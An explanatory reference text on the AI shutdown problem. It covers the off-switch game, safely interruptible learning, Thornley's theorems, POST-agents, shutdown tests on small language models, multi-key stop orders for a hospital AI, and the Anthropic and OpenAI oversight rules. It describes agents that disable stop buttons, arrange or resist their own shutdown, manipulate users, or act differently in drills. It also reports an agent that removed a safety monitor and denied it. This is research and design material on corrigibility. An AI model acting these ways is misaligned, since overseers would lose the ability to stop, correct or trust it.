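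The same blind spot can also lead the agent to cause its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 units for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it counts only outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, which now happens only on heads. The paper calls this "managing the news". An AI that ran a power grid on this basis would have a reason to arrange its own shutdown for the worst heatwaves, when the city needs it most.

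The authors could not find a utility function that met all their requirements, and they doubted that any simple combination of a normal goal and a shutdown goal would. They also pointed out that shutting down is hard to define. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building, dropping its tools immediately could endanger people nearby, while tidying up first could take days. This resembles the choice between a category 0 and a category 1 stop in machinery.

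### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach, in which the agent benefits from a working off switch. A robot is considering an action that will be worth *u* to a human. The robot isn't sure what *u* is, but the human is. The robot has three options:

- It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, which is worth E[*u*] on average.
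- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and leaving the off switch to the human.

A human who knows *u* will let the robot go ahead if *u* is positive and switch it off if not. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*u*, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[*u*], 0). Deferring is never worth less, because the human makes the right choice for each value of *u*, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them.

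Suppose the robot knows only that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5. If the robot defers, the human knows which case holds and blocks the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 9. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, even though it has no special rule about switches.

The game assumes that switching the robot off does no harm, which is rarely true of a critical service. This reference adds its own extension, where *K* is the harm from losing the service, the same quantity as *D* in the halting rule. A well-informed human now switches the robot off only when that is less harmful than the action. In the example, deferring is worth 9 − 0.1*K* for any *K* up to 40, so it is worth 7 at *K* = 20 and 5 at *K* = 40. Acting is also worth 5, so at *K* = 40 the robot gains nothing by deferring,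 because switching it off does as much harm as the mistake would.

People also make mistakes. If *K* = 0 again and the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 9(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 9 − 13*e*. This exceeds 5 only when *e* is below about 31%.

The two effects compound, because a mistaken stop now loses *K* as well. With *K* = 20, deferring is worth 7 − 29*e*, which beats acting only when *e* is below about 7%. The robot would therefore do better to bypass operators who are right 92% of the time. So the argument for deferring is weakest in systems where stopping does the most harm.

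### What the game leaves out

If the robot is certain that *u* is +10, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human, and deferring to a fallible one can only make the outcome worse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how uncertain the robot should be. A robot that is too sure of what people want, and knows that they make mistakes, has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too unsure will keep deferring and get little done. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot has to estimate the human's preferences from signals. In that model, the robot never has a reason to disable the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less than rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

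*The Veto Variable* (2026) recalls a caveat from the original paper: a robot with another way to learn *u* may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. In the example with *K* = 0, suppose a test would reveal *u* but reduce the value of the outcome by 1 unit. Testing is then worth 8, which is less than the 9 from deferring to a perfect human but more than the 7.7 from deferring to one who errs 10% of the time. As AI systems get better at running their own tests, the human's knowledge gives them less reason to defer.

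Soares and colleagues had the more basic objection that uncertainty about details doesn't help if the designers got the overall goal wrong. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist when people tried to stop it drugging them.

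### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent can also learn during training to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. If an interruption makes such an agent lose a reward, it may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do.

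Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate of how much each action is worth. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot can take either of two routes. Route A leads to a spot where carrying on is worth 10, but staff stop the robot there half the time, and a stopped robot earns nothing. Route B is worth 7, and staff never stop the robot on it. If we ignore the discount, Sarsa values route A at 5, the average of what actually happened, so the robot learns to take route B and avoid the staff. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the robot got to take it. It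 therefore values route A at 10, so the robot keeps taking that route and staff can keep stopping the robot.

Q-learning is already safely interruptible, provided that the robot still gets enough uninterrupted experience to explore. Sarsa has to be changed so that it updates towards the action the robot would have chosen by itself rather than the one the interruption forced on it. Both methods then give route A a value of 10.

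Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which learns from a stop that its action was bad, a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped. If the staff stop it because the floor on route A is slippery, it will keep rating route A as the best, and they will have to keep stopping it. That is acceptable as long as someone is always there to stop it. The method also gives the robot no reason to repair a broken stop button.

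### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Thornley examined how general the difficulty is. His three theorems suggest that agents with some seemingly ordinary properties will often try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed or try to get it pressed.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and it will try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. The theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, likes better odds of getting what it prefers, and has no objection to tampering itself.

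An agent could escape this by having no preference either way. The second theorem shows that this will be rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two outcomes or rates them exactly equal. For example, an agent might discover facts and always prefer finding more of them in a life of a given length. If it can find between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, there are 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If it rates a short life with three facts as equal to a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. Each long life can therefore equal at most one short life. The agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and it has a reason to influence the button in the other 30 or more.

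The third theorem suggests that patient agents would not be deterred by the time and energy that tampering usually takes. Suppose the fact-finder would give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow. Suppose it also doesn't care whether, after finding 50 facts, it shuts down immediately or idles for a day first. It follows that the agent would give up today's 50 facts, a whole day's work, to keep the button unpressed if a shutdown would prevent it from finding 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up more.

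Thornley thinks the patience and fine discrimination that make an agent useful also make it harder to keep shutdownable. This trade-off is especially awkward for critical services, because an AI that schedules power-line maintenance, for example, has to be patient enough to make sacrifices this year to prevent failures in ten years.

Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley expects this to help but doubts that it can provide assurance. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to tamper. *The Veto Variable* describes the researcher Paul Christiano's more hopeful view that training which rewards deference could plausibly make corrigibility stable. Neither view follows from a theorem, and deciding between them will require experiments.

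### How much the theorems show

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it shows less about real danger than people assume. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Once people ask, the agent learns that they expect a bad outcome if it continues. If it cares about that outcome, it may prefer to shut down. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

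Thorstad raises a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar. They assume that every goal consistent with an agent's training is equally likely to guide it in new situations, and most such goals would give it a reason to stay on. But an agent that has learned to refuse to steal many kinds of things will probably refuse to steal a new kind too, and an agent that has learned to obey stop requests could likewise keep obeying them in new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of an older theorem, arguing that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of how it will behave with the values it has.

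These are good objections to the claim that any capable agent will fight shutdown, but they are less reassuring for someone running a power grid. Thorstad asks whether an AI would shut down before causing an existential catastrophe, and the argument works best in that case because an urgent warning of catastrophe is strong evidence that the AI should stop. Operators also need to stop an AI for an inspection, or on a suspicion that is true one time in fifty. Such a request is weak evidence, and an AI that is confident in its own judgement may reasonably conclude that the operators are wrong.

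In some tests of deployed models, whether a model complied with shutdown depended on how clearly its instructions ranked shutdown above finishing the task.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The second and third theorems rely on complete preferences, so Thornley's solution is to give the agent incomplete ones. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. In training, it chooses at random between lives of different lengths.

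It would be alarming if an agent chose at random whether to obey a stop order. But outside training, an agent is never certain when it will be shut down. Resisting only makes a late shutdown more likely, and allowing shutdown makes an early one more likely. Thornley argues that a competent POST-agent facing such a choice will be *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up just to shift probability from one shutdown time to another.

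His example is a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow a shutdown, or give up one paperclip to resist it:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it compares the options' averages. A neutral agent instead compares the options one column at a time, and it always allows the shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in each column.

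A neutral agent can still plan ahead. Thornley adds conditions under which it acts as if it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. People who believed this about their own deaths would still save for retirement, but they wouldn't hire a bodyguard.

### Objections to neutral agents

Such people might also be reckless, and Thornley accepts that neutral agents would be too. In one of his examples, an agent can earn a user $1 honestly, or steal $2 and almost certainly be shut down before it can earn another $100. On average, the honest option brings in about $100 and the theft about $3. But theft gives $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals. He answers that the agent won't resist, so people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That seems fair for a shopping assistant, but in a control room, a single reckless choice could black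 out a city before anyone retrained the AI.

The argument also holds only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off in some way. Thornley thinks it almost always does, but there are exceptions. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. He proposes installing several independent ways to stop the agent, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

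Neutral agents can also manage the news. Before a coin toss, for example, such an agent might build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. Thornley expects this to be rare because these preparations use resources. An agent that did prepare would choose the method that used the fewest resources and wouldn't use more to hide it, so people would probably notice.

Another worry is that a POST-agent might build helper agents that aren't neutral. Copying itself would be easier, and the copies would also be neutral, but POST doesn't guarantee that the agent would copy itself instead.

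### Tests in mazes and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the idea in two settings. In the first, agents collected coins in small mazes before a scheduled shutdown, which they could delay by pressing a button. During training, each agent ran through the same maze 32 times with no memory of earlier runs. Each time it repeated a run length, it received less reward for its coins. The best strategy was therefore to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible within it.

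The agents learned to do both fairly well. In mazes they had not seen before, they collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers hadn't expected this and suggest that choosing at random stopped the agents from memorising the training mazes.

In the second setting, they trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written multiple-choice problems. They tested the models on new problems of the same kind and on harder ones with the structure of the paperclip example. In these harder problems, the model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every length.

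| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The second and third rows are encouraging because the training included no problems of that kind. But in theory a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence when it is shut down, and 30% is far above zero. The models would almost never do so if they always gave their most likely answer, but developers often let models pick among likely answers at random. Llama also overgeneralized from its training and became less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying improved its score at every length. These were small models answering written questions, and Cullen and colleagues plan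 to test agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

Thorstad objects that the maze results hide what he calls a safety tax. The researchers score an agent against the best possible result for the length of run it chose, so an agent that picks a short run isn't penalized for missing the coins in a longer one. Suppose the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 100. An ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral one that picks at random averages about 50. If the long run offered 1,000, the ordinary agent would collect 1,000 and the neutral one would average about 500.

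The researchers acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. If Thornley's argument is right, the tax would probably be smaller in practice, because a deployed agent wouldn't choose at random how long to run. It would do its normal work but wouldn't give anything up to run longer. Nobody has yet tested whether agents trained this way are useful in the everyday sense.

### Why a neutral agent won't defend the service

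An agent that won't give up anything to run for longer will be available less of the time. Suppose a year of service from the grid AI is worth 100 units, or 50 if something stops it halfway through, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker will forge a stop order. By giving up 1 unit, the AI could guard the channel that carries stop orders and cut that chance to 1%.

| | Value if nobody stops the AI | Value if someone stops it halfway | Average |
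|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Guard | 99 | 49 | 98.5 |

An ordinary agent chooses the guard. A neutral agent doesn't, because the guard makes it 1 unit worse off in each column. An agent with the correction term doesn't either, because it considers only the first column. This is the paperclip example with an attacker in place of the operators. The property that keeps the AI from resisting its owners also leaves it with no reason of its own to resist anyone else who can stop it.

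In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent that would be even easier for an attacker to stop. Its ultimate goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work as a means to that end. If it escapes human control, it switches itself off, which makes it a useful tripwire. A familiar objection is that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. However, a forged stop order would serve the agent's goal, so the agent is a poor choice for running a water supply.

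The owner of a critical service can have people and conventional software guard the stop channel, or give that job to the AI. Thornley's proposal has to exclude only one kind of preference, which is valuing resistance to shutdown for its own sake. But a duty to block stop orders comes close to that unless the AI can reliably tell authorised stops from unauthorised ones.

Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, which partly solves this problem. Anything else that disables the agent then counts as damage, which a neutral agent can use time or resources to avoid. In his example, a litter-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic because being hit by a car isn't a shutdown. By the same reasoning, a neutral grid AI could protect itself against malware or a fire in the server room, and the only attackers it wouldn't resist are those who could send the official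 signal.

However, the operators' last resort is to cut power to the servers, which isn't the official shutdown signal either. An AI that has a reason to protect its power supply from attackers has the same reason to protect it from the operators.

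## Whose stop order an AI should obey, and how it should stop

A hospital lets an AI run its power supply. The AI decides when to use the grid, the batteries or the diesel generators, and which wards get electricity when there isn't enough. One night a storm cuts the hospital off from the grid. If the AI stops and nothing takes over, the batteries will keep the ventilators and operating theatres going for 20 minutes. A stop order could come from any of four senders:

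- An attacker with a supervisor's stolen password wants to black out the hospital.
- A junior operator on the night shift sees the AI cutting power to a ward and can't tell why.
- The vendor has just discovered that its latest update makes the AI misread the batteries' charge.
- A government ministry wants every hospital to switch off this model after a death elsewhere.

The vendor's warning is correct, but neither the vendor nor the ministry knows that the hospital has lost grid power. The operator may have spotted the same fault or misunderstood a sensible decision. If the AI obeyed everyone, the attacker could cause a blackout with one password, but if it obeyed no one, it would keep relying on false battery readings and nobody could stop it.

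Definitions of corrigibility therefore usually limit whose orders count. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't resist attempts by "authorized parties" to change its goals. Holtman designed a safety layer that gives the agent a reason to protect the layer, and proved that the layer works as long as nothing in the agent's surroundings is strong enough to break it. How the agent should behave after a successful attack remained an open problem.

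Authorised people can also misuse a stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that an AI that accepts changes to its goals could serve narrow private interests, so somebody has to decide which channels are valid, who may use them and for what purposes. In the hospital, a vendor in a dispute over unpaid bills could send a stop order through the same channel used for safety warnings.

### When the power to stop an AI protects people

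Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out when being able to stop an AI makes a person safe. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

1. *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks, along with any helper agents it has created.
2. *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever stopping would be better for them than carrying on, given what they know. It can't achieve this if it hides its mistakes.
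3. *Caution*: shutting the agent down does the person no harm on average, compared with a neutral level that counts as zero.

They prove that a person can't lose on average from such an agent. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. In every other case, the result is at least as good as stopping. The average result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped. Under the third condition, always stopping gives an average of zero or better.

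Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the hospital's AI develops a fault that will do 30 units of harm. If a conventional controller is ready to take over, stopping the AI does no harm, so a sensible engineer stops it. But if the AI has let that controller fall out of use, so that stopping would do 50 units of harm, the same engineer leaves the faulty AI running. The AI has then avoided shutdown without disobeying anyone or hiding anything. The caution condition requires the agent to prevent such dependence.

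The condition applies only to the average, which is too weak for a hospital. A stop that leaves people 1 unit better off in 99 hours out of 100 and 50 units worse off in the remaining hour still averages about +0.5. A hospital should require caution in every hour, because patients in surgery during that one hour need the stop to be safe for them.

For a system such as an electricity network, Carey and Everitt want shutdown to involve more than switching the agent off. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user".

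They compare several ways to build such an agent. One of them, *causal indifference*, fixes the flaw in the previous section's correction term that led the grid AI to leave out the link that stops the batteries. A causally indifferent agent adds its normal utility, calculated as if nobody will press the button, to its shutdown reward, calculated as if somebody will. It ignores its own influence on whether anyone presses the button. With the link, the total is 99 + 0 = 99. Without it, the total is 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the AI includes the link. However, the agent still has no reason to keep people properly informed, so it may fail on vigilance.

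None of the earlier methods guarantees all three conditions. Carey and Everitt propose one that does, by having the agent do its task as well as it can while meeting them. But the agent has to understand vigilance and caution, both of which depend on what people value. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could specify those values exactly would have much less need for a stop button.

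Their model also contains only one person, and the proof's guarantee applies to whoever fills that role. If the hospital's AI mistakes the attacker for its user, the guarantee protects the attacker, not the patients.

### Three designs in the hospital

The shutdown-seeking AI proposed by Goldstein and Robinson would obey a stop order from any of the four senders, since even a forged order would serve its goal of being shut down. But critics object that misbehaving may be the quickest way for such an AI to get itself shut down, and in a hospital it could do that by dimming the lights in an operating theatre. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their design could be implemented with reinforcement learning and would avoid some of the usual reasons for an AI to seek power. Those advantages matter most in a laboratory testing a new model, where the model can be shut down safely.

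The researcher Max Harms has proposed giving an AI only one goal, corrigibility towards a designated set of principals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests ways to train this into language models, including practice with simulated principals, feedback that rewards deferring to people and empowering them, and attacks designed to provoke resistance. Such an AI would have a reason to protect its principals' control, so it might guard the stop channel and question an order that looked stolen, which Thornley's neutral agents would not do. How it treats the operator, vendor and ministry depends entirely on which of them are its principals. Because the patients' safety would not be a goal in itself, the AI would keep them safe only as long as its principals wanted it to.

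Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate goals in strict order:

1. deferring to people
2. keeping the off switch within their reach
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact on the world
5. doing its task, for a limited reward

A lower goal matters only when the higher ones are tied, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Keeping the power on falls under the last two goals, so harm to the hospital, however great, could not outweigh a valid stop order. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. A further theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create helpers. If training achieves each goal only approximately, the chance that the agent breaks a safety rule still has an upper limit.

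Nayebi's other main result is that no general procedure can determine, for every agent an attacker has modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. A procedure can check a fixed number of steps, so a hospital might be able to certify its AI for the next hour but not indefinitely. The hospital therefore also needs a way to stop the AI that doesn't rely on the AI's goals.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

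Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. The constitution's top priority is that Claude not undermine legitimate human oversight. If an appropriate principal wants to stop one of Claude's actions or pause the model entirely, Claude may object openly, but it should not lie, sabotage the attempt or copy itself elsewhere. Claude may also act as a "conscientious objector" and decline to take part in work it finds abhorrent.

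Claude may therefore refuse to act, but it may not resist being stopped. This distinction is clear for a chatbot but harder to apply in the hospital. Claude could refuse an order to cut the power to a ward, but it would have to accept an order to shut itself down, even if the ward lost power as a result.

The constitution also says that if Claude's principals have been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist a shutdown. Anthropic also asks Claude to be more suspicious of requests that unlock risky behaviour than of requests to be more careful. A forged stop order looks like a request to be careful, so it may get less scrutiny, although in this hospital it is the most dangerous message an attacker could send. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* includes how to handle claimed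 authority among the questions the constitution leaves open.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public rules for how its GPT models should behave, on October 29, 2026. The new version includes a separate principle on supporting human oversight and correction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report. The principle requires GPT to:

- cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and obey instructions to pause or abandon a task
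- accept that its own judgement may be wrong even when it is confident
- avoid hiding information, obstructing correction or evading monitoring, directly or indirectly
- raise any disagreement through proper channels where they exist

The principle is at the root level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The August version already barred the model from making escape from shutdown a goal, but had no separate principle on cooperating with shutdown.

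The rules also rank the senders of instructions. OpenAI comes first, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, quoted text and the output of other software have no authority by default, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. If the hospital's AI followed these rules:

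- It should ignore a stop order that the attacker hid in an email or a sensor reading, but it would probably obey one sent with the stolen password.
- It would normally obey the junior operator, unless the hospital's own instructions restricted who could order a stop.
- It would obey the vendor, if the vendor was OpenAI, ahead of the hospital.
- The ministry has no rank of its own, so it would have to act through OpenAI or the hospital.

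The ranking determines which instruction prevails, not whether a stop is safe. The October revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to one that users can override. A blackout is a side effect of stopping the hospital's AI, so the duty to accept the stop now outranks the duty to prevent the blackout. Under the 2025 version, the model had to default to inaction if two root-level rules conflicted, but in a hospital, inaction could mean leaving the power as it is or no longer supplying it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases, so the hospital would be a good example to add.

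Written rules don't guarantee behaviour either. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Obeying a stop that looks mistaken

Both companies ask their models to accept a legitimate stop even when the models judge it to be a mistake. The main argument for this is that the AI's judgement may itself be faulty. In a hypothetical set of 100 stop orders, the AI is faulty in 10 cases, and the fault makes it object every time. The other 90 orders are mistakes, and a working AI objects to the 10 most dangerous ones. Half of the 20 objections then come from a faulty AI, and they can sound as confident as the rest.

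If the operators can't tell the faulty AIs from the others, the probability *p* that an objecting AI is faulty is 0.5. By the halting rule, *pH* > *D*, they should stop it if the harm from a faulty AI is more than twice the harm from losing the service. If every objection were binding, all 10 faulty AIs would keep running.

OpenAI gives a more political reason. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Some critics of Anthropic's constitution add that the more values a model has of its own, the harder it is to treat its refusal to cooperate as a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

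But by this calculation, stopping is better only if *H* is more than twice *D*, and in the hospital it may not be. Suppose the junior operator orders a stop just after the AI has detected that the backup controller is broken. The AI is right about the danger, and if it obeys, patients on ventilators may die. A human engineer who refused the same order would probably be praised. This case is the strongest objection to obedience.

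Before stopping, the AI could warn the operator that the backup is broken, that a stop will cut power to twelve ventilators, and that the operator has ten seconds to cancel. Most operators would cancel, so the warning would save most of the lives that a veto could save. If nobody answered, the AI would stop, just as a train brakes when the driver doesn't respond to a passenger alarm.

An exception for stop orders that would cause deaths would also be easy to exploit. An attacker could keep a hijacked AI running by feeding it false readings showing that patients would die if it stopped. The vendor's bug could have the same effect by accident, because an AI that wrongly detects empty batteries will predict that any stop would be fatal.

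One option is an AI that overrides only mistaken stop orders. Carey and Everitt study a version of this, which they call *shutdown alignment*. The agent works out for itself when it needs to shut down, so nobody has to supervise it constantly. If it is also cautious, it still can't leave people worse off on average. But in one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user orders, because it has correctly worked out what the user values. A user who changed their mind and wanted to be obeyed could not make it comply.

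None of these replies helps a patient whose operator ignores the warning. A hospital that adopts the rule accepts that a mistaken stop may occasionally kill someone. A working fallback would make such deaths much rarer, and a hospital without one shouldn't give an AI sole control of the power. The case for obedience would weaken if engineers found a reliable way to tell a healthy AI's objections from a faulty one's.

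### How many keyholders should have to agree

The hospital can make stop orders harder to forge by giving digital keys to several people and requiring some of them to agree. Say there are five keyholders: the duty engineer, a senior doctor, a hospital director, the vendor's safety officer and an official at the ministry. At any moment, each keyholder is reachable with probability 0.9, and an attacker controls each key with probability 0.02.

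If *k* of them have to agree, a stop is possible when at least *k* are reachable. For *k* = 3, the probability is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five people are reachable. The same formula with 0.02 and 0.98 gives the chance that an attacker has enough keys to forge a stop.

| Keyholders who must agree | Stop is possible | Attacker can forge a stop |
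|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| Two | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| Three | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| Four | 91.9% | 0.00008% |
| All five | 59% | about 1 in 300 million |

If a stop requires only one of the five keys, almost nothing can prevent a genuine stop, but an attacker has nearly a one in ten chance of being able to forge one. If it requires all five, forgery is practically impossible, but a genuine stop fails about 40% of the time. Requiring three is a balanced choice, because an attacker would need three keys to force a stop and would have to prevent three key holders from approving a stop in order to block it.

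The right number of keys depends on how much harm the stop does. Suppose there is one real emergency and one attempted forgery a year, and a genuine stop that fails leads to 100 units of harm. For a gentle stop that does 1 unit of harm, the expected annual harm is about 0.1 units with one key and 0.05 with two. The difference is so small that the hospital might accept one key for speed. For a stop that blacks out the whole hospital and does 300 units of harm, the expected annual harm is 29 units with one key, 1.2 with two and 0.9 with three. The junior operator could therefore hold a key that triggers only the gentle stop, while three of the five keyholders would have to agree to an immediate cutoff.

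All these figures assume that keyholders become unreachable, or have their keys stolen, independently of one another. But a storm that takes down the phone network could cut off all the keyholders at once. If there is a 1% chance that nobody is reachable, even the one-key stop fails about once in 100 times, not once in 100,000. Similarly, shared software could let an attacker steal all the keys at once. If there is a 1% chance of that, the chance of a forged three-key stop rises about 130-fold, to 1%, and requiring all five keys would barely help. The keyholders should therefore use different devices and networks, for the same reason that plants use different types of sensor.

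A simple device outside the AI should check the keys, so that the AI doesn't have to judge whether an order is genuine. The scheme also works only if no keyholder can bypass it. For example, a vendor that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off without anyone else's key.

### A handover with a deadline

An AI that keeps running for two minutes after a stop order may be either refusing to stop or properly handing over control. The hospital can tell which only if it has defined the handover in advance. After a valid order, the AI makes a category 1 stop, in which it starts nothing new, tells its helper agents to stop, passes its settings to the conventional controller and shuts down. If it hasn't finished by a fixed deadline, a separate timer cuts it off.

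*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) ties corrigibility to safe shutdown procedures that are "already designed and ready to execute". People have to supply these procedures. The conventional controller should also be able to read the state of the generators and switches directly, in case the AI passes on false settings.

The hospital's engineers and doctors should set the time limit, with a regulator checking it. They can run drills to measure how quickly the conventional controller takes over. If it always does so within two minutes, three minutes is a reasonable limit. The AI could suggest a figure but shouldn't choose one, because its judgement is in doubt once it has been ordered to stop. If an AI with a reason to stay on could extend its own deadline, it could keep finding tasks to finish and put off stopping indefinitely without technically refusing.

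Even a three-minute handover is sometimes too long. Suppose an immediate cutoff does 10 units of harm, because the wards go dark until the conventional controller starts, while a handover does 1. If the suspected fault in the AI would do 2 units of harm a minute, the handover does at most 7 units in total, so it is better even if the fault is certain. If the fault would do 5 units a minute, the expected harm of the handover is 1 + 15*p*, where *p* is the probability of the fault, so an immediate cutoff is better once *p* exceeds 0.6. The keyholders should make that choice and decide whether to extend the deadline if the conventional controller fails to start.

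The hospital can find out whether this works only by practising it. But an AI that recognised a drill might hand over perfectly and then behave differently in a real emergency. The revised Model Spec partly addresses this by telling GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when someone describes the task as a test. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's reason is that people can measure a model's safety accurately only if it behaves the same in tests as in real use.

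## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a customer that feared its supplier could stop the AI

In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, excluded its supplier Anthropic under two different laws, partly because it feared the company could stop its AI during a military operation. One court struck down the first exclusion, and another upheld the second.

### Weapons that must always work and never misfire

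Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its weapons with locks that open only with a code. A lock makes unauthorised use much harder, but the weapon is useless if the code doesn't reach its crew. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force once set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would never delay a launch, but the Air Force denied it.

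Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, deals with a similar problem in software. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 version of the directive has three requirements that bear on stopping one:

- Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.
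- A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or get further input from the operator.
- AI in weapons must follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. It leaves commanders and operators to decide whether to stop a weapon, and gives the manufacturer no part in that decision.

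### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

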